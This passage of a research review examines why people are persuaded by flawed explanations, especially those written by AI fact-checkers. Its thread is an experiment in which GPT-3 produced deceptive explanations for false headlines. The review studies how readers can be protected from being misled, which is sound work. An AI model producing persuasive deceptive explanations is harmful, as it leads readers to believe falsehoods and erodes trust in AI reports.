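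V(believable) + I(believable) > V(unbelievable) + I(unbelievable)

and this only says that people accept believable conclusions more often. In the example from Dube and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 77% without a conflict and 54% with one, even though believability did not affect discernment.

The slower responses are harder to explain by belief alone, because people who consulted only their beliefs should respond equally fast whether or not the conclusion followed. But the delay could come entirely from people who worked out the logic and overruled their first impression, so it does not show that those who accept an invalid argument have sensed a problem.

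In Evans and colleagues' recordings, some students talked only about the conclusion. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted it 86% of the time if it followed from the premises and 73% if it did not. When it was unbelievable, they rejected it 98% of the time if it did not follow and 70% if it did. So the premises seem to have influenced them a little, although they may have thought about the premises without saying so. A reader of the bus-tour explanation might likewise have a vague sense that something is missing and still believe the headline.

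### Other people's arguments

People are more critical of an argument when they think somebody else made it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) showed this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people five syllogisms, each with an unstated premise, and asked them to choose an answer and explain it. Participants then saw each problem again with another participant's answer and argument, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer.

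When asked afterwards, 53% said they had noticed. Of the others, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments for invalid answers more often (66%) than their arguments for valid ones (41%). In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was similar, at 58%.

This result is encouraging for AI explanations, which are always someone else's arguments. But the participants also believed they disagreed with the conclusion, and Trouche and colleagues think people evaluate even others' arguments superficially when they agree with the conclusion. A reader who already suspects that Planned Parenthood would announce something like "Abort-a-Palooza" may therefore judge GPT-3's argument as leniently as their own.

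Even with the added scrutiny, people were not good judges. They accepted a third of the bad arguments and rejected two fifths of the good ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.64, about the same as in Trippas and colleagues' analysis. The comparison is rough because 64% of the people who had solved the problem correctly noticed the swap, against 41% of the others, so the group that did not notice contained a larger share of weaker reasoners.

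### When an invalid argument is good evidence

So far, accepting an invalid argument has counted as a mistake. That is fair when people are told to judge whether a conclusion necessarily follows, but people reading the news rarely need certainty. Psychologists such as Hahn and Oaksford use Bayesian probability to study everyday arguments, asking how much the premises should change a person's confidence in the conclusion. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, point out that theories of this kind do not need to set logic against belief.

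The calculation uses odds, the probability that the verdict is true divided by the probability that it is false. If E is the reason given, then

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if the verdict is true) / P(E if the verdict is false)

One invalid explanation is that Biden visited American troops in Poland because he was in Poland in March. If he visited them there that month, he was certainly in the country. Suppose there was otherwise a 10% chance that he was there. His being in Poland is then 10 times as likely if the headline is true as if it is false, so a reader who started out 50% confident in the headline should now be about 91% confident. A reader who dismissed the explanation because it is invalid would be ignoring good evidence.

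The bus tour supports its headline much less. Suppose a reader gives the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline a 5% chance, and puts the probability that Planned Parenthood would announce such a tour at 30% if the headline is true and 20% if it is false. The reader's confidence should rise only to about 7%. But a hurried reader who mistakes the tour for the event in the headline will raise the first probability to 100%, and their confidence will rise to 21%. On this account, the reader overestimates how strongly the tour supports the headline. Knowing only that the argument is invalid would not correct this error, since the argument about Poland is invalid too.

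These examples assume that the reason is true. When an AI system gives the reason, a reader also has to consider why. GPT-3 had argued both for and against every headline, so the fact that it gave a supporting reason was almost no evidence that the headline was true. The participants did not know this, and many might reasonably have assumed that an AI fact-checker would give reasons only for verdicts it had grounds for.

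The Bayesian account also makes the main experiment harder to interpret. If readers respond to strength of evidence, an invalid explanation that offers strong evidence should persuade them, and a valid one with an implausible premise should not. Valid and invalid explanations would then differ in their effect only if the valid ones happened to offer stronger evidence. Perceived support, which predicted belief in false headlines, is closer to what readers should be judging under this account, although they can misjudge it.

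### Arguments and fallacies in the age of language models

Recent studies have moved from syllogisms to the kinds of argument people meet online. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate how logical comments were, with labels crediting the comments to different sources. People rated hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from a few cases, and false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more, as more logical than slippery slopes and appeals to what the majority thinks (p < 0.001).

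Some of this leniency may be sensible on the Bayesian account. A few cases can be decent evidence about a group whose members are much alike, so a hasty generalisation may still provide some weak support for its conclusion. A false dilemma is harder to defend this way because it depends on leaving out the other options. People were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not a comment contained a fallacy, so their confidence did not indicate whether the logic was sound.

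The same study found that the labels biased people's judgements more than those of the language models. This seems to conflict with Mercier and Sperber (2019), who expect a speaker's status to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how good they find it once they have made that effort. They cite an experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments similarly whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. Both results could be right if people who rate online comments put in little effort. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) also reports that people become worse at detecting fallacies when an AI system gives the argument an emotional framing.

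Seeing an argument for the other side may help more than studying a single argument. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants worked with a language model on questions with two possible answers, and some also saw arguments that the model had written for each answer. Those who saw the arguments moved 1.07 towards the model's guess on a log-odds scale (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.22), compared with 1.60 (1.44 to 1.76) for those who didn't. If the scale uses natural logarithms, someone who began undecided would end up 74% confident in the guess after seeing the arguments and 83% confident without them. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong (p < 0.001).

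The experiment did not vary whether the arguments were valid, so participants may not have become better at spotting bad logic. They may instead have become more cautious because they saw that the model could argue for either answer. Participants in Danry and colleagues' experiment could not see this, because each was shown a single verdict on a headline and, at most, an argument for it.

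## Which features other than logic make a bad explanation convincing?

Readers who miss a logical gap in an AI explanation may be responding to something other than its logic. For example, irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations can make a text seem better to people who know little about the subject. There is weaker evidence for the famous finding that people will accept any reason, even an empty one. Research has found that AI explanations can raise trust, but higher trust doesn't show whether people have become better or worse at judging what they read.

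### Empty reasons

The finding about empty reasons comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a study conducted at a copying machine in a university library in New York. Experimenters asked 120 people who were about to use the machine whether they could go first. They gave no reason, said "because I'm in a rush", or said "because I have to make copies", which is empty because everyone uses the machine to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

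| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues conclude that people follow a script for small requests and comply if the person asking gives a reason. People consider what the reason is only when the favour takes some effort. Someone who cares little about a headline might likewise accept any verdict on it that comes with a reason, whatever the reason is.

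The experiment is too small to establish this. Nine of 15 people granted the small favour when given no reason, and 14 of 15 did when given the empty reason. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.08 for this difference. Langer and colleagues reported a significant result (p < 0.05) by comparing the group given no reason with the other two groups combined. The difference between the effects for small and large favours is also uncertain. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts it at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 19. The post also describes how later writers left out the large favours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for instance, wrote that people accepted almost any statement in the form of an explanation.

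Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same procedure with other reasons. People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the speaker's control also worked less well than the original requests, and neither study replicated the original result. Folkes concluded that people do think about what they hear. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

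Both sides could be partly right, because an objectionable reason is easier to notice than an empty one. A listener can answer "I don't want to wait" by saying that nobody does, but would have nothing to object to in "I have to make copies." Readers of AI explanations might likewise notice an offensive or absurd reason but miss one that adds nothing. However, letting a stranger go first differs from believing what the stranger says, so even a solid result at the copying machine would be only indirect evidence about belief in headlines.

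In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to software. They asked 30 people to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, and another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third group read how the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain the recommendation was.

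| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues do not test these differences for significance because the groups are small. By Fisher's exact test, the difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), although trust was only one of several questions. The difference in meal choices could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

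The supposedly empty explanation for the salad also promised participants that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", since the algorithm had calculated it. The group without explanations apparently did not get this promise. All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the presence of a reason.

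Another experiment had a contrasting result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Participants mostly kept to their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw these bogus explanations followed the AI. People may have strong opinions about songs that an explanation can contradict, but few have opinions about how a nutrition app works.

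Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. The main experiment compared deceptive explanations only with bare labels, so part of the explanations' added effect could come from the word "because". Adding a group that read "This is TRUE because the available information supports it" would show how much of the effect does. Two of Danry and colleagues' results suggest that the content matters too. Explanations had no significant added effect for trivia, though they contained just as many reasons as those for headlines, and GPT-4's scores for perceived support predicted belief in false headlines.

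### Irrelevant neuroscience

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) came closer to directly testing the quality of an explanation against a peripheral cue. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation that either mentioned the brain or did not.

One of the findings is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition is that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people overestimate.

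The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised the novices' and students' ratings of them, but not the experts'. Experts were less satisfied with good explanations that contained neuroscience than with those that didn't.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people and 18 findings. Participants rated up to four explanations from −3 to 3. Every finding appeared with all four versions of its explanation. This avoids a weakness of the main experiment, in which valid and invalid explanations had different headlines.

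People again preferred good explanations, which doubled the odds of a higher rating in the regression compared with bad ones. The effect of the neuroscience depended on how much people knew. The table shows how much the neuroscience multiplied those odds, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Participant's background | Number of people | Effect of irrelevant neuroscience on the odds |
|---|---|---|
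| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

On these estimates, an irrelevant sentence about the brain was at least as convincing as a real explanation to people without a university degree. The regression assumes that the effect changes steadily from one education level to the next, so the estimates for the lowest and highest levels are less certain than they look. The note under the regression table implies that the sign should be reversed, but only the reading used here agrees with Väth and colleagues' conclusions.

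The experts resisted the neuroscience, but expertise had no significant effect on how far people rated good explanations above bad ones. Some experts gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only repeated the finding. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference on a seven-point scale. A reader could likewise learn to ignore technical language in an AI explanation and still miss a gap in its logic.

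Väth and colleagues also found no sign of the effect Weisberg and colleagues had reported, in which neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. If the newer result is right, the neuroscience made people more willing to approve of explanations in general without making them worse at telling good from bad. This would resemble belief bias, on the view that belief bias is a lower threshold for accepting arguments.

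A cue can also affect which of two explanations people choose. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes another experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which participants compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon.

Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Väth and colleagues ran a classroom version in which 887 students rated explanations of a single finding, the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and left the bad one almost unchanged (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). The same finding produced a similar pattern online, and ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations. A researcher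 who tested only one finding could therefore have concluded that neuroscience makes explanations less appealing.

Michael and colleagues (2013) combined an earlier experiment with ten of their own and concluded that adding a brain image to an article has little or no influence on whether people agree with it. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people considered the same neuroscience study sound and persuasive when its result fitted their beliefs and judged it harshly when it did not. Technical detail in an AI explanation may therefore be most convincing when the reader already finds the headline plausible.

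Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it than when they rated how convincing it was.

Deceptive explanations are dangerous because they can lead people to believe something false. Weisberg and colleagues, however, told their participants that the curse of knowledge exists and asked them only to judge how well a text explained it. The bad explanations also differ from the bus tour example because they restate the finding, which explains nothing but is a valid argument. The experiments show that a cue can compete with the quality of an explanation, but they do not test whether it can hide a logical gap.

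### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of research from two abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. Both came from well-cited papers. Eriksson added a final sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, with an equation and the claim that "a mathematical model" described "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything the equation's symbols could stand for.

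| Field of degree | Number of people | Average gain from the equation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The average gain was statistically significant but was less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Familiarity with research did not protect people, since those who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as large a gain as those who had read between 10 and 100. Training in mathematics may have helped people with science degrees, but they differ from others in many ways and Eriksson did not test the mechanism.

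Some of the gain may come from readers reasonably guessing that the researchers did extra work, since the added sentence says they built a mathematical model. Readers who cannot follow the equation also cannot see that it is out of place. Eriksson did not vary the quality of the research, so the experiment cannot show whether an equation would make up for a bad argument.

### Confidence, citations and reasoning steps in AI text

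A language model can make any text sound confident, as well as add technical detail or an equation to it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) analyses advice that language models and humans gave to people taking a quiz. The humans used hedging words about 40% more often, and the paper suggests the models' confident style as a plausible reason they were more persuasive. It adds that this style may backfire when a model argues for an answer that the quiz-taker knows is wrong. The study measured which answers people chose, which is a better measure than trust. But comparing AI advice with human advice is a poor way to test whether confidence persuades, because the two differ in content as well as tone. The 40% figure also describes only the advice, so it doesn't measure how many more people the confident wording persuaded.

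*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) can separate tone from logic because it randomly gave a model's displayed reasoning steps a hedged, neutral or confident tone, regardless of whether they contained an error. The hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and the confident ones used phrases such as "without doubt". The researchers checked that these edits did not change other features, such as length. The same flawed reasoning can therefore appear in any of the three tones, much as Weisberg and colleagues' bad explanations appeared with and without neuroscience. The paper cites earlier research in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers, while hedging lowered it.

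Showing the reasoning steps could itself be a cue, since a long calculation looks like evidence of careful work. To measure this effect, an experiment needs one group that sees only the answer and another that sees the answer with irrelevant or wrong steps, because valid steps give readers a good reason to agree.

Citations are harder to classify, because readers can use them to check an answer or merely notice them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they give the answer little support. An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether an AI system's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. The researchers recorded whether participants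 clicked on the sources and whether their final answers were right. Clicks help to distinguish people who checked the evidence from people who may have been reassured by the links. The experiment did not vary the logic of the explanations, so it addresses the broader question of whether sources help people with wrong answers, rather than whether they distract people from bad arguments.

The label "AI" can also be a cue, although it made no significant difference in Danry and colleagues' 2022 experiment. It may matter in other settings, such as those where people trust human authors much more than AI, or the reverse.

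### Feeling informed and judging correctly

Recent work on more elaborate AI explanations shows that researchers can easily raise trust without learning whether people judge better. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and images that explained the predictions of seven machine-learning models, for tasks such as estimating credit risk or spotting defects in circuit boards. Participants saw each chart or image with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a statement about understanding how the machine-learning model worked and another about trusting its prediction.

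| | Without the AI-written explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and appeared in all seven tasks. Participants with the least experience of such charts gained most. Felt understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust, but Truss and colleagues note that they could not manipulate understanding or measure it objectively with their design.

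The experiment did not measure whether participants judged correctly, because they did not have to predict what a model would do or decide which of its predictions to reject. The explanations may have taught them something or merely made the charts feel less intimidating, and the ratings would rise in either case. The experiment also included no flawed explanations, so it can't show whether people would have trusted good ones more than bad ones.

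The texts also contained other reasons for trust. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to present the charts as decision-support tools and to mention any accuracy improvement reported in the original studies. The circuit board explanation included the finding that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A participant who trusted the prediction more after reading this might have been responding to evidence about performance. The explanations also followed a fixed order under headings such as "How to Read It", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of layout from that of wording.

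In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information lowered trust on every scale but did not lower participants' confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers. A cue that raises trust might similarly leave decisions unchanged.

One way to measure judgement is to record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe a score for resisting bad advice:

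relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person stayed right / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

If someone starts with the right answer in ten cases where the AI is wrong and gives it up in four, the score is 0.6. A second score measures how often people who start out wrong accept correct advice. With both scores, a participant who rejects all advice doesn't appear to have good judgement.

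In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted important features of a case, explanations that showed similar examples, and explanations that did both. None improved people's reliance on the AI compared with advice without an explanation. Explanations with examples made the model's predictions seem easier to interpret, but were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice. A greater sense of understanding, like the one Truss and colleagues found, can therefore accompany worse decisions.

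The public data from the main experiment on headlines would allow a similar calculation. One could count how many participants who initially leaned towards the truth still did so after receiving a deceptive verdict. Comparing technical explanations with plain ones, or confident explanations with tentative ones, would show which features went with giving up a correct belief, although the explanations compared would still be about different headlines.

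### When a cue is a fair sign of quality

Responding to a cue can be reasonable. A reader who cannot assess an argument may do well to consider whether similar texts are usually right. The Bayesian calculation for invalid arguments also applies to cues, with the cue in place of the reason.

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and hedges 10% of its correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. It is then 1.5 times as likely to sound confident when it is right as when it is wrong (90% against 60%), so a confident verdict should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 86%. A hedged verdict should lower it to 50%. A reader who ignored tone in this case would lose useful information.

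Suppose the developer trains the system to always sound confident, without making it more accurate. It will then sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong, so its confidence gives readers no reason to trust a verdict beyond the original 80%. Readers who learned from the older version that confidence is a good sign will trust the new one too much. They will also lose the hedges that used to mark its weakest answers.

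Technical vocabulary can be a sign of a good explanation when it is difficult to use well. A person who writes about the frontal lobe has usually studied the brain, and colleagues may object if the details are wrong. Novices who preferred the explanations with neuroscience might have been relying on the vocabulary in this way. They were mistaken because the researchers had added the same sentences to good and bad explanations. Experts didn't need to rely on the vocabulary because they could see that the sentences were irrelevant.

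The connection between style and knowledge is weaker in a language model, because it can produce the same vocabulary and tone for either verdict. GPT-3's honest and deceptive texts were so similar in features such as length and sentiment that these features would have been little help in telling them apart. The presence of a reason would not have helped either, because the explanation group received one with every verdict.

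Citations could be more informative if a system finds real sources more easily for true statements than for false ones. A reader can test this by checking whether the sources for a few answers support what the system wrote. If most do, a citation on the next answer is some evidence that the answer is correct. If the system attaches equally impressive links to everything, the reader has to open the source each time.

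## When do people read an AI explanation closely enough to judge its argument?

The bus-tour explanation can mislead a reader in several ways. They may skip the text and rely on the verdict, or read every word without noticing that a tour under another name does not show that the headline is true. They may also notice the gap but believe the headline anyway because they trust the system. Reading an explanation, judging its argument correctly and changing one's answer are therefore separate outcomes, and researchers cannot distinguish them if they record only people's answers.

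People seem to engage more with an explanation when it makes checking easy or when the AI's verdict surprises them. There is much less evidence that they then judge the argument well. Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used sentences about food, paths through mazes or highlighted words rather than a language model's prose.

### Following advice without learning from it

Testing what people remember can show whether they thought about an explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, did this with a nutrition quiz. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each question depended on one fact (for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat), and each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help or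 feedback, and the third tested what they had learned.

A simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant helped participants with some facts. For others, participants answered alone and then learned whether they were right, sometimes with an explanation. The scores below show how much of the possible improvement participants made between the first question and the third. Someone who went from half the answers right to three quarters would score 0.5.

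| What the Meal Assistant gave | Participants | Learning with the Meal Assistant | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" | Learning from an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after an initial answer | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In all three experiments, the Meal Assistant helped people answer the current question. But when it recommended a meal, they learned no more than from being told "correct" or "not quite", although they did learn from the same explanations given as feedback. They learned from the Meal Assistant only when it gave a fact without recommending a meal, so that they had to work out for themselves which meal the fact favoured.

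The second design resembles that of the main experiment on headlines, where participants also answered before seeing the AI's feedback. Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to think harder about the advice after committing to an answer, but found no sign of this in what participants learned.

The evidence for shallow reading is indirect, however. A participant could read that avocados are fatty, see that this supports the recommendation, and forget it a few minutes later. Gajos and Mamykina also never compared explanations with and without a recommendation in the same experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. A replication of the third experiment with volunteers only gave the same result, which makes this difference a less likely explanation. (The paper gives the size of the replication as both 270 and 300.)

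Leaving out the recommendation helped participants with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, more than it helped others. They scored 0.39 for learning from the explanation alone, and the rest scored 0.26. This fits the elaboration likelihood model. But the Meal Assistant was always right, so participants never had a bad argument to reject. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how people read explanations, but not about whether they can tell good reasons from bad.

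### The cost of checking

People may skip an explanation because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against the benefit of getting it right. On this account, an explanation should reduce over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

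Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a reduction in medium ones. It did reduce over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If this estimate is in log-odds, as the size of some other estimates suggests, the path divided the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about six.

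Another group read the path in words ("left, left, up, right") beside the maze. The words contain the same information but take more work to check, and these participants accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. By contrast, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues liken the written paths to logical arguments in prose. The comparison is useful, but most AI explanations are harder to verify than a maze path. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and everything needed to check it is on the screen. A reader of the bus-tour explanation can check from the text whether the headline follows, but not whether the tour exists. Even after finding the gap in the argument, they know only that this argument fails, and would need another source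 to find out whether the headline is true. On the cost-benefit account, they therefore have less reason to check than someone in a large maze.

The account also predicts that people will check more when more is at stake. In the fourth study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking perfectly earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents more at the higher rate. The higher bonus reduced over-reliance by an estimated 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46), which would divide the odds of over-reliance by about 2.5.

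This does not show that the money made people read explanations. Half of the participants had none to read, and the researchers do not report whether the bonus had a larger effect on the other half. Someone earning 50 cents may have solved the maze alone. The 1981 experiment on final-year exams is better evidence that stakes make people weigh arguments, because it varied both the quality of the arguments and how much the issue mattered to the students.

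Vasconcelos and colleagues count time as part of the effort of checking, but they did not vary how much time people had. A deadline should have the same effect as a larger maze with a written path, making the verdict the easiest thing to go by. People may go fast even without a deadline. In their nutrition experiments, Gajos and Mamykina report a median time of six minutes for the study, or an average of at most 15 seconds for each of the 24 questions. But they did not randomly assign anyone to hurry, so the effect of time pressure on how people read AI explanations remains a prediction.

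### When the verdict is a surprise

A surprising verdict gives people another reason to look at the explanation. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, suggest that users start with a simple theory of how a system works and examine it only when the system does something they didn't expect. Their system, the E-meter, rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It could also colour each word to show its effect on the rating.

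The suggestion that surprise leads people to examine a system more closely comes from interviews with 12 students, two of which the researchers could not analyse because they had no audio. Each student wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience and commented aloud on the E-meter's rating. One was puzzled that the overall rating was slightly negative when most of the coloured words were green, which meant positive. After more thought, the student worked out that a strong word such as "upset" could outweigh several mild ones. This is a good example, but the researchers did not measure how closely anyone examined the system or compare surprised users with others.

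The same interviews seem to appear in a companion paper, which adds a survey of 41 people online. There, Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, measured surprise as the gap between a person's rating of their own text and the E-meter's. They then asked how accurate the E-meter was. The published regression table seems to have two rows mixed up. Swapping their coefficients and standard errors makes them agree with the p values and gives

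perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.41V − 1.74W + 1.06VW

where V is the gap and W is 1 for people who saw the coloured words and 0 for the others.

Seeing the coloured words lowered the E-meter's perceived accuracy from 7.0 to about 5.3 when it agreed with the writer, but raised it from 2.8 to 4.2 when it was three points off. The words had no estimated effect when the E-meter was off by about 1.6 points, or 1.3 with the coefficients as printed. These numbers are rough because only about 18 people saw the coloured words.

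This result is discouraging when explanations are deceptive, because the people with the most reason to object to the rating viewed it more favorably after seeing how it was produced. One wrote that the system "got several individual things wrong" but had done a good job overall. Surprise may lead people to an explanation that then reassures them.

Something similar may have happened with the headlines. Participants doubted most of the false ones, so being told "This is TRUE" should have surprised them and made them read the reasons. Yet those reasons raised belief by a further quarter of a point. A later study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), supports the link between surprise and attention. In an exploratory analysis of people who had first recorded their own choice, attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. But attention is only the first of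 the three outcomes, and a reader who pays attention still has to find the flaw.

### What readers do with an explanation they doubt

Finding a flaw may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using AI predictions. Half guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with AI predictions, six of which were wrong.

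For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a word in the biography, contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed two similar people, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

With the feature explanations, there were 31 cases in which a participant had been right alone and then saw a wrong prediction. They stayed with the right answer in 13 and ended up wrong in 18. Chen and colleagues used the recordings to find out why:

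| What participants expressed before following the wrong prediction | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Little confidence in their own judgement | 5 | 3 |
| Agreement with the explanation | 3 | 3 |
| Disagreement with the explanation | 0 | 4 |

In the last four cases, participants read the explanation and found fault with it, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still followed the AI. Their answers alone would not have distinguished them from people who never looked at the explanation.

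Doubt also led some participants to the wrong answer when the AI was right. In six cases, a participant who had answered correctly alone saw a correct prediction with a feature explanation and then answered incorrectly, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the weight of one feature.

Other participants thought of reasons to accept what they had doubted. One saw the prediction "professor" next to highlighted medical words, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the explanation. Readers of the bus-tour explanation can do the same. Reading closely gives people more opportunity to do this, because they have to notice a mismatch before they can explain it away.

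The recordings also suggest that people who know less about a subject need the explanation more and read it more closely, but are less able to judge it. Participants with a strong view of the answer often decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation. One, who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot, said they would ignore the AI. Participants who felt unsure studied the explanation more closely, but tended to follow the prediction if they found nothing wrong or couldn't make sense of the explanation. The main experiment cannot test this pattern because it measured only self-rated knowledge.

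Explanations that showed similar examples worked better than those that listed features. With examples, participants who had answered correctly on their own kept their answer in 24 of 38 cases where the AI was wrong. It often helped that they could see the AI had been wrong about the similar people too. Readers can use such errors to judge the system's reliability without following any argument.

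The numbers are small, and the participants were unusual. Nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI. Thinking aloud may also have made them pay more attention than usual. That makes their failure to act on their doubts more striking, but neither kind of explanation was a written argument whose logic they could check.

### Explanations from language models

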